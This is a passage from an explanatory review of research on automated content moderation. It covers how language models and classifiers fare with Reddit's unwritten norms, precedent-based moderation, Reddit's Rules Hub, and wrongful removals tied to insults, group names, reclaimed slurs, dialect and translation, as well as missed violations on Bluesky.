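Kim and colleagues tried to infer unwritten norms from what moderators had removed. They trained a small classifier for each subreddit on comments from 2016 and 2017. They split each comment into two pieces, had the classifier score each piece, and added the scores to predict whether moderators had removed the whole comment. This taught the classifier to score fragments, so the researchers could then give it a single word or phrase and measure how strongly it predicted removal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

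The word "Trump" scored 1.00 on r/Games and 0.93 on r/history, but only 0.58 on r/politics, where it was on topic. "Russian" scored 0.96 on r/politics because members used it to accuse one another of being Russian spies. On r/Games, place names such as "Utah" scored high, which suggests that moderators there were unusually strict about digressions. The names of some games and companies also scored high there. The researchers read the comments containing these names and found that moderators had often removed them for criticising game companies. They guess that the moderators thought such complaints added nothing to the discussion. A newcomer or a model would be unlikely to predict these removals from a rule about low-quality comments.

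The same study tested whether written rules help. ChatGPT's F1 was 0.56 when told only that a comment came from Reddit, 0.70 when also told the subreddit's name, and 0.68 when given the rules as well. Classifiers trained on each subreddit's removals scored 0.81. Kim and colleagues suggest that the rules didn't help because ChatGPT already recognises the most common violations, such as abuse and spam, and because the official rules often don't make clear how moderators apply them.

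The comparison is imperfect because the wording of the question also changed. When the researchers gave ChatGPT only the subreddit's name, they asked whether moderators would delete the comment. When they gave it the rules, they asked whether the rules prohibited the comment, so a correct "no" would be scored as wrong if moderators had deleted the comment anyway. The rules did help in the subreddits with the most distinctive habits, raising F1 from 0.32 to 0.48 on r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 on r/Games, but these scores were still far below those of the trained classifiers.

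The detailed policy helped in the test on Bluesky, but that policy spells out its exemptions, whereas a subreddit's rule may be a single sentence that only regulars understand. Written rules probably help a model about as much as they would help a stranger, so a community that wants better decisions could start by writing down what its moderators take for granted.

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied what communities like, which removals don't show. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half from the top 5% by votes in their subreddit and half from the bottom 70%, and asked models to tell the two groups apart. With a plain prompt, general models such as GPT-4o missed more than 80% of the top-voted comments.

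Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes. The model often marked down short, witty or mildly profane comments as low effort or unprofessional, and on gaming forums it mistook in-jokes for irrelevant comments. On r/AskHistorians and similar forums, it instead overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or too simple for experts.

The 80% figure should be read with care because the prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5%. A model that took the question literally would answer "no" most of the time, although half of the test comments were at the top. Prompts that had the model reason first, or weigh the comment against a list of human values, cut the misses by nearly 30 percentage points. A fairer measure is AUROC, roughly the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen ordinary one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.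 The best prompted model, GPT-4o with the parent comment included, scored 0.62. Small language models trained on the subreddits' own votes reached 0.71, and an even smaller type of classifier, trained separately for each subreddit, reached 0.74. None of these scores is impressive, and votes also depend on when a comment appeared and how many people saw it.

A model that doesn't understand why a comment is popular won't necessarily delete it. This misunderstanding matters most when a rule bans low-effort comments, because the model must tell a lazy remark from a good short joke. GPT-5.2's 43% on such rules is consistent with this explanation, but the two studies used different models and neither tested the connection.

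### Learning from past decisions

If moderators' practice contains information that their rules lack, an obvious remedy is for the platform to give the model their past decisions, either in training or when the model judges a post.

Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) took the first route in *Asking For It* with ModQ, a pair of small models that read a comment alongside all of a community's rules and pick the rule it breaks, if any. They trained the models on removals from Reddit and from Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit with public moderation logs. One advantage of the Lemmy logs over PluRule's data is that the researchers could retrieve the rules in force on the day of each removal. To stop one of the two models from memorising "rule 3" as the answer, they shuffled and renumbered the rules during training and sometimes deleted one, occasionally the correct one.

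The better of the two ModQ models had an F1 of about 0.87 in separating removed comments from permitted ones on Lemmy. Its test was easier than PluRule, on which GPT-5.2 scored 58%. Samory and colleagues drew their permitted comments at random from the same communities, rather than from the arguments that contained the removed comments, and even a word-counting classifier scored 0.76 at recognising permitted comments. ModQ did worse on 20 communities and 20 rules that the researchers had kept out of its training, though it still beat earlier systems on most kinds of rule. In uncertain cases it tended to answer "safe", so it was more likely to miss a violation than to flag a permitted comment. Samory and colleagues recommend it for flagging comments to a moderator, and a volunteer with some technical skill could afford to run it.

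Mazzoni and Failla took the second approach and gave their models precedents (earlier moderation decisions) along with each new comment. The two models, Jev and Laya, read text as a language model does but return only a choice from a list, a probability or a score. For each comment, software retrieved the five most similar comments with known outcomes from the same subreddit. They compared each model's answers when it was given all the rules with its answers when it was also given the five precedents. They also ran the comparison on HateModerate, an existing test set with 41 labels for different parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy. The table gives the share of decisions that were exactly right, including the choice of rule.

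| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six largest communities in PluRule | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PluRule's full test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

In the six large communities, precedents raised the share of violations that Jev matched to the right rule from 37% to 62%, while the share of permitted comments that it left alone stayed at about 68%. The precedents helped Laya only slightly on Reddit, so a platform can't assume that they will help every model.

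On the full test set, Jev's gain shrank from twelve points to five. The main reason is probably a lack of precedents. PluRule's test set covers all 1,989 communities, but only 861 have examples in the part of the data Mazzoni and Failla took their precedents from, so there was nothing to retrieve for about 40% of the test pairs. Even in communities with some history, the five nearest comments often didn't include a violation of the rule in question. They included one in only 9% of relevance cases, compared with 52% of civility cases, so precedents are scarcest for unusual local rules, where they are most needed.

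One version of Jev seemed to beat GPT-5.2 on the full set, scoring 58.3%. It saw the precedents without the written rules, and could answer only that a comment broke one of the rules broken in those precedents or that it broke none. It left 90% of permitted comments alone but identified only 27% of violations correctly. Much of its score came from leaving comments alone, since a model that never flags anything scores 50% on PluRule.

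Jev also gives a confidence score for each choice, so a platform could let it act alone when confidence is high and pass the rest to people. But a confidence level that is good enough for one task can be unsafe for another. In the six large communities, 45% of Jev's decisions had a confidence of 0.8 or more, and 80% of those were right. On the full test set, 41% reached that level and 68% of those were right, while the rest were wrong in some way, if only in the choice of rule. On a set of Bluesky posts, where Jev had to decide only whether a post was safe or unsafe, 72% of its decisions reached that level and 94% of those were right.

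### Copying the moderators' mistakes

A system trained on past moderation decisions also learns from the bad ones. Kim and colleagues noticed that the word "mod", short for moderator, strongly predicted removal in many subreddits, so they had chatbots write 50 harmless comments containing it. Of their 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50 comments. This is probably because moderators had removed many complaints about themselves, so the classifiers learned to react to the word even in comments few moderators would want removed, such as a polite question about whom to contact. In 16% of the subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that mentioned a "mod", though this overstates the real rate because the researchers had built a dataset in which half of all comments were removals.

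Precedents carry a similar risk. With the Facebook policy, Mazzoni and Failla tried replacing the rule names in the precedents with meaningless codes and leaving out the written policy. Jev was right 52.5% of the time with the codes and 50.9% with the real names. Evidently, it could do as well by matching a post to similar past cases as by knowing what the rule was about. That is fine when the past cases are sound, but if one moderator removes sarcasm and another allows it, the outcome for the next sarcastic comment may depend on whose decisions are among the five nearest precedents.

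Similar wording is also a poor test of whether two cases are alike. In the town forum under its original rule, the past case closest in wording to "The mayor is a clown" might well be "You're a clown, Pete", which the moderators rightly removed. The two posts share most of their words, but they differ in whom they insult, which was the difference that mattered under that rule.

A model that follows precedent may treat similar comments more consistently than human moderators do, and members can live with a strict rule more easily than with an unpredictable one. But the model can also apply a moderator's bad habit to every post in the forum, whereas the moderator applies it only to the posts they see. If the platform then stores the model's decisions as new precedents, the habit will look better established as these decisions accumulate.

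One advantage of precedents over training is that people can read them. A moderator who wonders why a comment was removed can look up the five cases used and delete a bad one so that later decisions don't draw on it. Mazzoni and Failla point out that knowing where a precedent came from makes bias visible but doesn't remove it, so someone still has to review the cases. A small collection of decisions that the moderators have reviewed and still agree with would probably be safer than the whole archive, though it would leave even more comments without a close match.

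### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit began offering communities a system like this in 2026. Until then, most automated enforcement of community rules on the site had relied on Automod, which looks for words and patterns that moderators specify. The new Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post or comment goes against the "intent" of a rule, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Under a rule against insults, it could flag an insult that contains none of the listed words and leave alone a joke that contains one.

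Moderators still write the rules. According to a Reddit statement quoted by Social Media Today, they also choose which rules the system enforces and whether it sends a post that breaks one to their review queue, filters it or removes it. They can preview a rule's effects before switching it on, which Android Authority describes as trying it on older posts, and can later check logs to see why the system acted. A cautious group could let the model remove abuse by itself and have it send suspected low-effort posts to a person, which would suit the strengths and weaknesses that PluRule found in GPT-5.2.

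Reddit tested Rules Hub for some months with moderators from more than 700 communities. In August 2026 it made the tool available to newly created subreddits and planned a wider release for later in the year. Reddit acknowledges that Rules Hub is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. This is the clearest finding from the trial, since Android Authority's report gives no error rates.

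One reason to start with new subreddits is that they have few unwritten customs for a model to miss. But they also have few old posts on which to preview a rule, so the moderators who get the tool first are the least able to check it.

Established moderators worry about what they might lose. The Next Web (2026) reports that Reddit plans for Rules Hub and related tools to eventually take over Automod's enforcement work, while Automod's other functions remain. The design company ZURB quotes a moderator on r/modnews, Reddit's forum for announcements to moderators, who called Automod "load bearing" and wrote that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. This is one secondhand complaint, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is plausible for a subreddit whose rules depend on formatting, past posts or local taste. Automod filters are crude, but a moderator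 who has spent years adjusting one knows fairly precisely what it will catch, and would have to learn that again for a model that judges intent.

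## Why permitted posts are removed

A language model doesn't need Automod's list of forbidden words, but particular words still cause many of its wrongful removals. For example, it may remove a post for containing an insult that the rules allow, or a slur that somebody is quoting to condemn it.

### Insults that the rules allow

In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 3,400 posts. They gathered text from public datasets and had xAI's Grok-3 merge some of it in pairs so that a single post could break several rules. DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o then labelled the results, and a human expert chose the label when all three disagreed. These hard cases make up 30% of the test, and posts with nothing objectionable make up another 30%.

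The first part has 1,400 posts, and models had to name every kind of violation in each post from a list of 12. Of the posts that broke a rule, 81% broke more than one. Models found the common violations but overlooked rarer ones in the same post. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 was 0.79 when every label counted equally, but 0.54 when every kind of violation counted equally, so that the 34 cases of drug abuse had as much weight as the 575 insults. If a model caught the insult in a post but missed the remark about disability, the platform would still remove the post but might give its author an incomplete reason.

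The better models seldom flagged harmless posts in this part. DeepSeek-v3.1 had a "safety accuracy" of 0.97. Dong and colleagues define this as the share of harmless posts that a model leaves alone, but their published decimals fit a calculation over all 1,400 posts. If they calculated it that way, DeepSeek wrongly flagged at most 42 of the 420 harmless posts.

Wrongful flags were much more common in the second part, where a post could be offensive and still allowed. Models judged 2,000 posts under four sets of rules, with instructions to treat anything not expressly forbidden as permitted. The table shows the rules and DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 with the rules alone and with two worked examples added to the prompt.

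| Setting | What the rules forbid | Rules only | With two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News livestream comments | Hate over nationality, sexual orientation or religion; discrimination over class; immoral behaviour in general | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Esports live chat | Hate over sexual orientation or religion; insults about gender; discrimination over disability | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Shopping reviews | Insults and immoral behaviour in general; hate over nationality or sexual orientation | 0.76 | 0.77 |
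| Coding discussion | Prejudice over gender or nationality; insults about appearance; hate in general | 0.47 | 0.55 |

DeepSeek's precision averaged 0.44 across the four sets, so more than half of its flags were typically wrong. Its F1 averaged 0.60, which at that precision implies that it caught nearly all the violations and that its errors were mostly flags on permitted posts. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules but 0.51 under the esports rules, which allow most insults.

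Adding two examples raised the average F1 across six models by 0.03 in the second part and made no difference in the first. One example showed someone calling another person a clown, with an explanation that the rules allowed it, but the average gain under the esports rules was still only about 0.02.

Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. In the first part, DeepSeek-v3.1's score, which weights every kind of violation equally, fell from 0.57 to 0.47 when it reasoned. In the second part, which tested changing rules, its F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.65. Each answer took 70 seconds instead of 10. GLM-4.5 did worse on both parts when it reasoned. Dong and colleagues recommend turning reasoning off for moderation. That makes sense for live chat, where 70 seconds is too long to wait, but DeepSeek gained more from reasoning on changing rules than it did from the two examples.

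### Does safety training override the rule?

Dong and colleagues' main explanation is that safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful content, makes it react to offensive words in a way that can override a permissive rule. They add that esports chat is full of slang and trash talk. But they used the same 2,000 posts for all four settings, so the "esports" posts were no rougher than the "shopping reviews". Only the rules and the correct answers under them differed.

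The number of violations also depended on the rules. The shopping rules forbid general insults, the most common offence in the test, with 591 cases. The esports rules forbid rarer offences, which appear in fewer than 500 posts in total, according to the published counts. When violations are rarer, precision falls even if the model's error rates stay the same, as in the earlier example of a million posts.

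Suppose that 800 of the 2,000 posts break the shopping rules and 425 break the esports rules, and that under both sets of rules a model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 23.3% of permitted posts. Under the shopping rules it makes 720 correct flags and 280 wrong ones, a precision of 0.72. Under the esports rules it makes about 382 correct flags and 368 wrong ones, a precision of 0.51. These match GPT-4.1's two precision scores, so its precision could have fallen this much without any rise in its false-positive rate. Dong and colleagues don't report the actual number of violations under each set of rules, so readers can't tell from the paper whether that rate rose.

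An unclear rule may also lead models to remove permitted posts. All six models in the two-example test scored lowest on the coding forum, not the esports chat. The coding forum's rules require a model to tell prejudice from insult, and "hate in general" could mean all hate or only hate with no particular target. The two examples raised scores most on this forum, by an average of 0.07, which fits confusion about the rules at least as well as a persistent reaction to offensive words.

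The labels are another weakness, because the three models that supplied most of them were also tested. If those models are too strict about permitted insults, the test will count the same strictness in other models as correct and understate the problem. Honest disagreement about a post has the opposite effect, because reasonable answers are counted as errors. In the first part, the Chinese model Kimi K2 allowed a boast about "bad bitches waiting on me" as casual slang. With web search switched on, it classified the phrase as demeaning to women. The test counts only the second answer as right, though many people would agree with the first.

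Some evidence favours the override explanation. GPT-4o mini flagged an insult that the rules permitted, giving as its reason that they did not permit it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified the insult as permitted and passed the same post. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on which the company built gpt-oss-safeguard, often gave no usable answer. Under the esports rules, this happened on 39% of posts with the larger model and 94% with the smaller one. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) reports a similar problem with memes, where separate safety checks on the picture and the text were triggered before the model could consider them together.

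But safety training doesn't push every model towards removal. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several models the same 1,400 or so items from seven safety tests, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both models have had some kind of safety training. A version of the Llama model trained to reason flagged about 17% of the harmless items but missed more of the harmful ones than the original did. The newer gpt-5.4-mini flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones. Many of the items are requests to a chatbot rather than social posts, and Hu did not vary the rules, so the figures show only that models can flag either too much or too little.

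A proper test would compare a model before and after safety training, under both a strict and a permissive rule. The comparison on Bluesky came close. It tested Llama Guard 4 against the general model from which Meta made it, and Llama Guard 4 moderated worse. Safety training probably does override platform rules, especially in small models and in those trained for fixed safety categories. But the fall in GPT-4.1's precision is weak evidence of this. A platform that sees the same pattern should check its false-positive rate before blaming the model's training.

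### Names of groups

A model can also react to a word that isn't offensive. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, two of which appear in the table below. HateXplain consists of short posts in which the hate is mostly explicit, while in the Social Bias Inference Corpus it is mostly implied.

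| Service | Explicit hate: harmless posts flagged | Explicit hate: hateful posts missed | Implied hate: harmless posts flagged | Implied hate: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

All five services flagged more harmless posts in the first dataset and missed more hate in the second. Heavy reliance on individual words would explain this pattern, because implied hate often contains no obviously hateful words.

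The errors also depended on which group a post was about. A third dataset, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written statements about minorities. Google's service flagged 385 of the dataset's 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 harmless ones. Google's AUROC on ToxiGen was 0.76 for women but 0.41 for disabled people, which is worse than guessing. Microsoft's was 0.49 for LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's service was the most consistent, scoring from 0.82 to 0.93 across the eight groups.

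These gaps might arise because the statements about one group are harder to judge. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the name of the group in each sentence, replacing a word for a minority with one for the corresponding majority. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmless sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term. The gap was only 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+", and sentences with words for Latin American people usually scored slightly lower than those with words for white people.

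The likely cause is the training data. Annotators had labelled 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing one of this experiment's group names as hate speech. A system trained on data like that learns that the names predict abuse, but they don't when gay or Muslim people write about their own lives.

Hartmann and colleagues then read 928 of the wrongful flags. To show them which words had led to each flag, software hid words in the post and measured how the score changed. For Google's service, 26 of the 50 words that contributed most to wrongful flags on ToxiGen were names of groups. The next table breaks down each service's wrongful flags by type of harmless post, leaving out some smaller categories and the cases that the readers could not settle.

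| Kind of post | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Descriptive statement | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Slur in a post that wasn't hateful | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Speech against hate | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |

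These are shares of each service's mistakes, and they also depend on how often each kind of post appears in the data, so Google's 0% for reclaimed slurs does not mean it handled them well. The readers also decided that between 2% and 13% of the "harmless" posts were hateful.

The audit is more than two years old, and not all the services used current kinds of language models. Amazon's used BERT, an older and much smaller design. OpenAI has since replaced its model from that time, and a November 2026 study covers the replacement, but only for one type of language.

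### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group with pride or affection, which linguists call reclaiming it. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compare two sentences from HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues' 2021 test. "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an attack. The four systems that Röttger and colleagues tested classified only 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs correctly, but they handled harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues point out that training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. A model is therefore less likely to wrongly remove a post for an offensive-sounding word if its training data contains many harmless uses of that word.

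The November study, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. Members of the groups these slurs target had labelled whether each post's use was reclaimed, assuming its author belonged to the group. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the systems' agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word, and almost every system scored below zero for the n-word. Most systems were less accurate than simply labelling every post as reclaimed, which would have been right about 59% of the time.

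WildGuard, a safeguard model, flagged every post containing reclaimed language. Its developers built it to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, but Chance and Chang tested it on posts that weren't requests, so it is the wrong tool for moderating a platform. The general models they tested, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, were also old, and newer ones may do better.

In this test, defining reclaimed use in the policy brought GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation service closer to the human labels but took Llama 3 further away. ShieldGemma, Google's safeguard model, improved the most, with its F1 rising from 0.45 to 0.64 after Chance and Chang added a line saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The line lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for hateful ones. The model had mostly become more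 lenient, so it would avoid some wrongful removals but also miss more abuse.

The right answer is often uncertain even for people. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same posts, measured how much members of each group agreed with one another. On a similar scale, agreement was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The systems' agreement with the majority label follows much the same order. Chance and Chang take the systems' poor results on the n-word as a sign that current systems serve Black users worst. That may be so, but part of the gap could come from the labels, on which Black annotators hardly agreed. Only six people annotated posts containing that word, all recruited through networks of AI researchers.

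Whether a post is permitted can depend heavily on who wrote it, which is rarely clear from the post alone. Chance and colleagues found that for the n-word and the f-word, Perspective's scores were closer to annotators' judgments of a post by an outsider than of the same post by a member of the group. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a model to estimate whether an author was LGBTQ+ and combined it with a detector for Italian and Spanish. The combined system performed about as well as an ordinary detector. A platform that used this method would also be guessing its members' sexuality, and many of them might object to that more than to an occasional wrongful removal.

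### Dialect

A post's dialect can raise its score even when the post contains no slur. In African American English, "she be working late" means that she often works late, and it differs from the standard version only in grammar. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. Annotators became less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

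The bias has persisted beyond that generation of datasets. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, on average rated African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English. Both results concern older classifiers, so they don't show how a current language model with a written policy would perform.

The same bias could plausibly get into language models through reward models, though. Developers train language models partly with reward models, which score draft answers so that the language model learns to produce the kind people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on African American English than on mainstream English, and often gave the dialect lower scores. A language model trained this way might learn to rate the dialect as worse writing.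 To test whether it would also remove more posts in the dialect, a platform could give its moderating model the same message in both varieties of English under the same rule.

### Quotation, counter-speech and news reporting

People who report abuse or argue against it often have to repeat it. Dong and colleagues include in their prompts an example of a note for training moderators, which gives "go back to your country" as a phrase to remove. The note breaks no rule, but it contains the same words as a post that would. News reports also repeat abusive language, which may explain some of Llama Guard 4's wrongful flags on newspapers and other verified organisations on Bluesky.

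*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) describes an experiment on 144 posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half of the posts used a misogynistic slur against someone and half objected to such language. The researchers hid the slurs, so a classifier had to rely on the surrounding words, such as the Hindi for "don't say" or "wrong". The best classifier cleared all 72 posts that objected to the slurs but missed 14 of the 72 attacks. This suggests that the words around a slur often carry enough information to protect the person objecting to it, and that the slur itself may draw a classifier's attention away from them. However, the classifiers were simple and the posts were purpose-built, and real arguments are messier.

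Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, used five small open models to sort real tweets about women in the British Parliament into sexist, anti-sexist and neither. One event they chose was a newspaper report that Angela Rayner had tried to distract Boris Johnson by crossing and uncrossing her legs. The report drew both sexist jokes and angry replies to those jokes. The models labelled too many tweets as sexist and often misclassified the anti-sexist ones. The highest F1 score, averaged over the three classes, was 54%.

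Where three people had judged a tweet, Dutta and Banducci oddly used the minority view, so a tweet that two people thought neutral and one thought sexist counted as sexist. This should have produced more sexist labels than a majority vote, yet the models flagged even more tweets as sexist. The labelling method therefore casts less doubt on the finding that the models over-flag than on the F1 score. All five models are now old, and the smallest had only half a billion parameters.

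If a platform wrongly removes the reply and leaves up the insult, readers see the abuse without the objection to it. Adding an exemption for quotation and criticism to the policy should help a model that follows its instructions avoid this mistake, but abusers can exploit the exemption. Someone can write "people shouldn't say this" before a slur they are happy to spread, and a model that allows every post with such a disclaimer would leave the slur up.

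### Translation

A platform may translate posts into English before judging them, and a literal translation can make an expression of affection look like a threat. In Lebanon and Syria, people say something like "may you bury me" to those they love, meaning that they hope never to outlive them. A model that receives only the English might reasonably flag the phrase because it refers to death.

Models that read many languages directly avoid this step, but translation can still affect them through their training data. Sabadin and colleagues note that much of the training data for recent multilingual safeguard models is machine-translated from English. Training a model on English insults translated into Arabic does not teach it how Arabic speakers tease their friends.

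Sabadin and colleagues tested whether five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual safeguard models, could tell hateful sentences from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but scored close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. Bad translations in the training data, a shortage of examples or the variety of Arabic dialects could explain this, but the scores don't separate these causes.

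Sabadin and colleagues found that if only wrongful removals are counted, a language that a system handles very badly can look the most fairly treated, because a system that recognises almost nothing in a language also wrongly flags almost nothing. One of the five systems had its highest rates of both wrongful removals and missed abuse in the same language.

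## Why violations are missed

Missed violations are harder to count than wrongful removals. The author of a removed post can complain, but the platform has no record of a missed violation unless somebody reports it. To find unreported violations, researchers have to read the posts the platform took no action on. They can do this on Bluesky, which publishes both its users' posts and its moderation labels.

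### What Bluesky left up

Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025 and used them to build ModerationBench, a test set of 4,000 posts. It has four parts of 1,000 posts each: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers separately judged every post against Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. The first two scored 0.81 for agreement, where 1 is perfect, and disagreed mostly about rudeness, intolerance and threats. Bluesky leaves those three labels to human moderators, while software applies most labels for sexual images, gore and self-harm.

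The table compares Bluesky's own moderation with that of four vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Each model had Bluesky's full policy in its prompt.

| System | Random posts: violations caught | Random posts: flags that were correct | Lookalikes of labelled posts: violations caught | Lookalikes: flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% | 87% | 80% |
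| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% | 88% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 62% | 44% | 84% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% | 86% | 72% |
| Bluesky | 12% | 100% | 0% | (no flags) |

Bluesky scored zero on the lookalikes because the researchers picked posts it had not labelled, so the random sample is a fairer comparison. In that sample, the models caught about five times as many violations as Bluesky, but they still missed a third or more, and many of their flags were wrong. Gemma 4 caught 92% of violations when its prompt contained typical past decisions instead of the detailed policy, but only 31% of its flags were correct.

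Majumdar and colleagues don't break down the models' recall by category, but a related audit breaks down Bluesky's. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) found 27 violations in 1,000 random posts. Bluesky had labelled 6 of them, a recall of 22%. Recall in ModerationBench was 12%, but with so few violations the difference comes to about three posts. Ten of the 27 were of kinds that Bluesky's software is meant to catch, and it caught 6 of them. Bluesky caught none of the violations that it leaves to people.

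Human moderators probably miss violations because they can't read everything and mostly see what users report. They are also slow to act. The median post labelled rude had been up for more than eight days before it was labelled. The models did better in the table partly because they were given every post in the test, and Bluesky's moderators might have labelled many of the same posts if they had seen them.

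The software misses violations for a different reason. Bluesky sends images to Hive, a commercial classifier that scores each picture for dozens of visual concepts, and fixed rules turn some of the scores into labels. Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled posts with a single image and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. They ran these lookalikes through the rules Bluesky published in 2024. Bluesky may have changed the rules since, but they reproduced 93% of its labels on the original posts. The rules flagged 47 lookalikes, and the researchers read the other 289 and identified 36 violations.

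Hive detected something in all 36 cases, but Bluesky's rules didn't act on it. In 22, Hive gave a relevant concept a fairly high score that fell short of Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, it gave a high score to something no rule covered, such as a generally suggestive pose. A language model with a written policy should do better on those 14, because one sentence about sexually suggestive images can cover poses that would otherwise each need a rule.

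Llama Guard 4, which flagged too many harmless Bluesky posts, also missed many violations. With Bluesky's policy in its prompt, it caught 61% of the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, compared with 96% for the general model Meta built it from. Llama Guard often missed insults, gore and less explicit nudity, although the policy defined all three.

### Hostility without hostile words

Implicit hate often relies on irony, euphemism or knowledge that isn't in the post. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes it as still far harder to detect than open abuse. For example, someone might write on a town forum, "This street was so clean before those families moved in." Every word is ordinary, and a reader can recognize the hostility only by knowing which families moved in and what people tend to say about them.

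All five commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited in 2024 missed more implied hate than explicit hate. Larger language models also have trouble with implied hate. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Zeng and colleagues showing that GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors.

A more recent test suggests that models now catch rudeness about as well as people do but have more trouble with discrimination and threats. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, gave seven models English posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled rude, intolerant or threatening, along with unlabelled posts. On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky's decisions 84–91% of the time, and human judges agreed with one another 83–92% of the time.

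The researchers then looked only at posts on which all the human judges agreed. The models caught 95–98% of the rude posts and wrongly flagged 4–9% of the acceptable ones. In the tests for intolerance and threats, they flagged almost no acceptable posts, but all except GPT-5 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b missed more violations than in the rudeness test. The lowest detection rate was 72%.

One would expect that pattern if wording reveals rudeness more reliably than it reveals discrimination. But the definitions could also explain it. The models received only one line for each label, and intolerance was defined as "Discrimination against protected groups." A cautious reader might decide that a nasty remark about a group isn't quite discrimination. Fuller definitions would be easy to try before concluding that the model's understanding is at fault. The test also used violations that moderators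 had already found, which are probably more obvious than those nobody reported.

Some apparent misses are disagreements about what the rule covers. One post in ModerationBench read "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie." Gemma 4 labelled it a threat because it advocated violence. Qwen 3.5 allowed it as a political opinion that threatened nobody in particular. Bluesky's policy can be read to support either answer, so a platform that wants such posts removed needs to say so in its policy.

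Other violations involve no hostility. In *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need*, Cao, Domingo and colleagues (2023) found that about 80% of the rules in three subreddits had nothing to do with toxicity. They tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on the rules of r/AskHistorians, and on half of them the models' precision or recall was below 70%. The moderators they surveyed thought neither model was good enough to be useful on 6 of the 23 rules, including those on sources and digressions. Those models are old, but GPT-5.2 also had trouble with rules about evidence and relevance in PluRule, which suggests that this weakness has lasted.

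### The thread, the speaker and the picture

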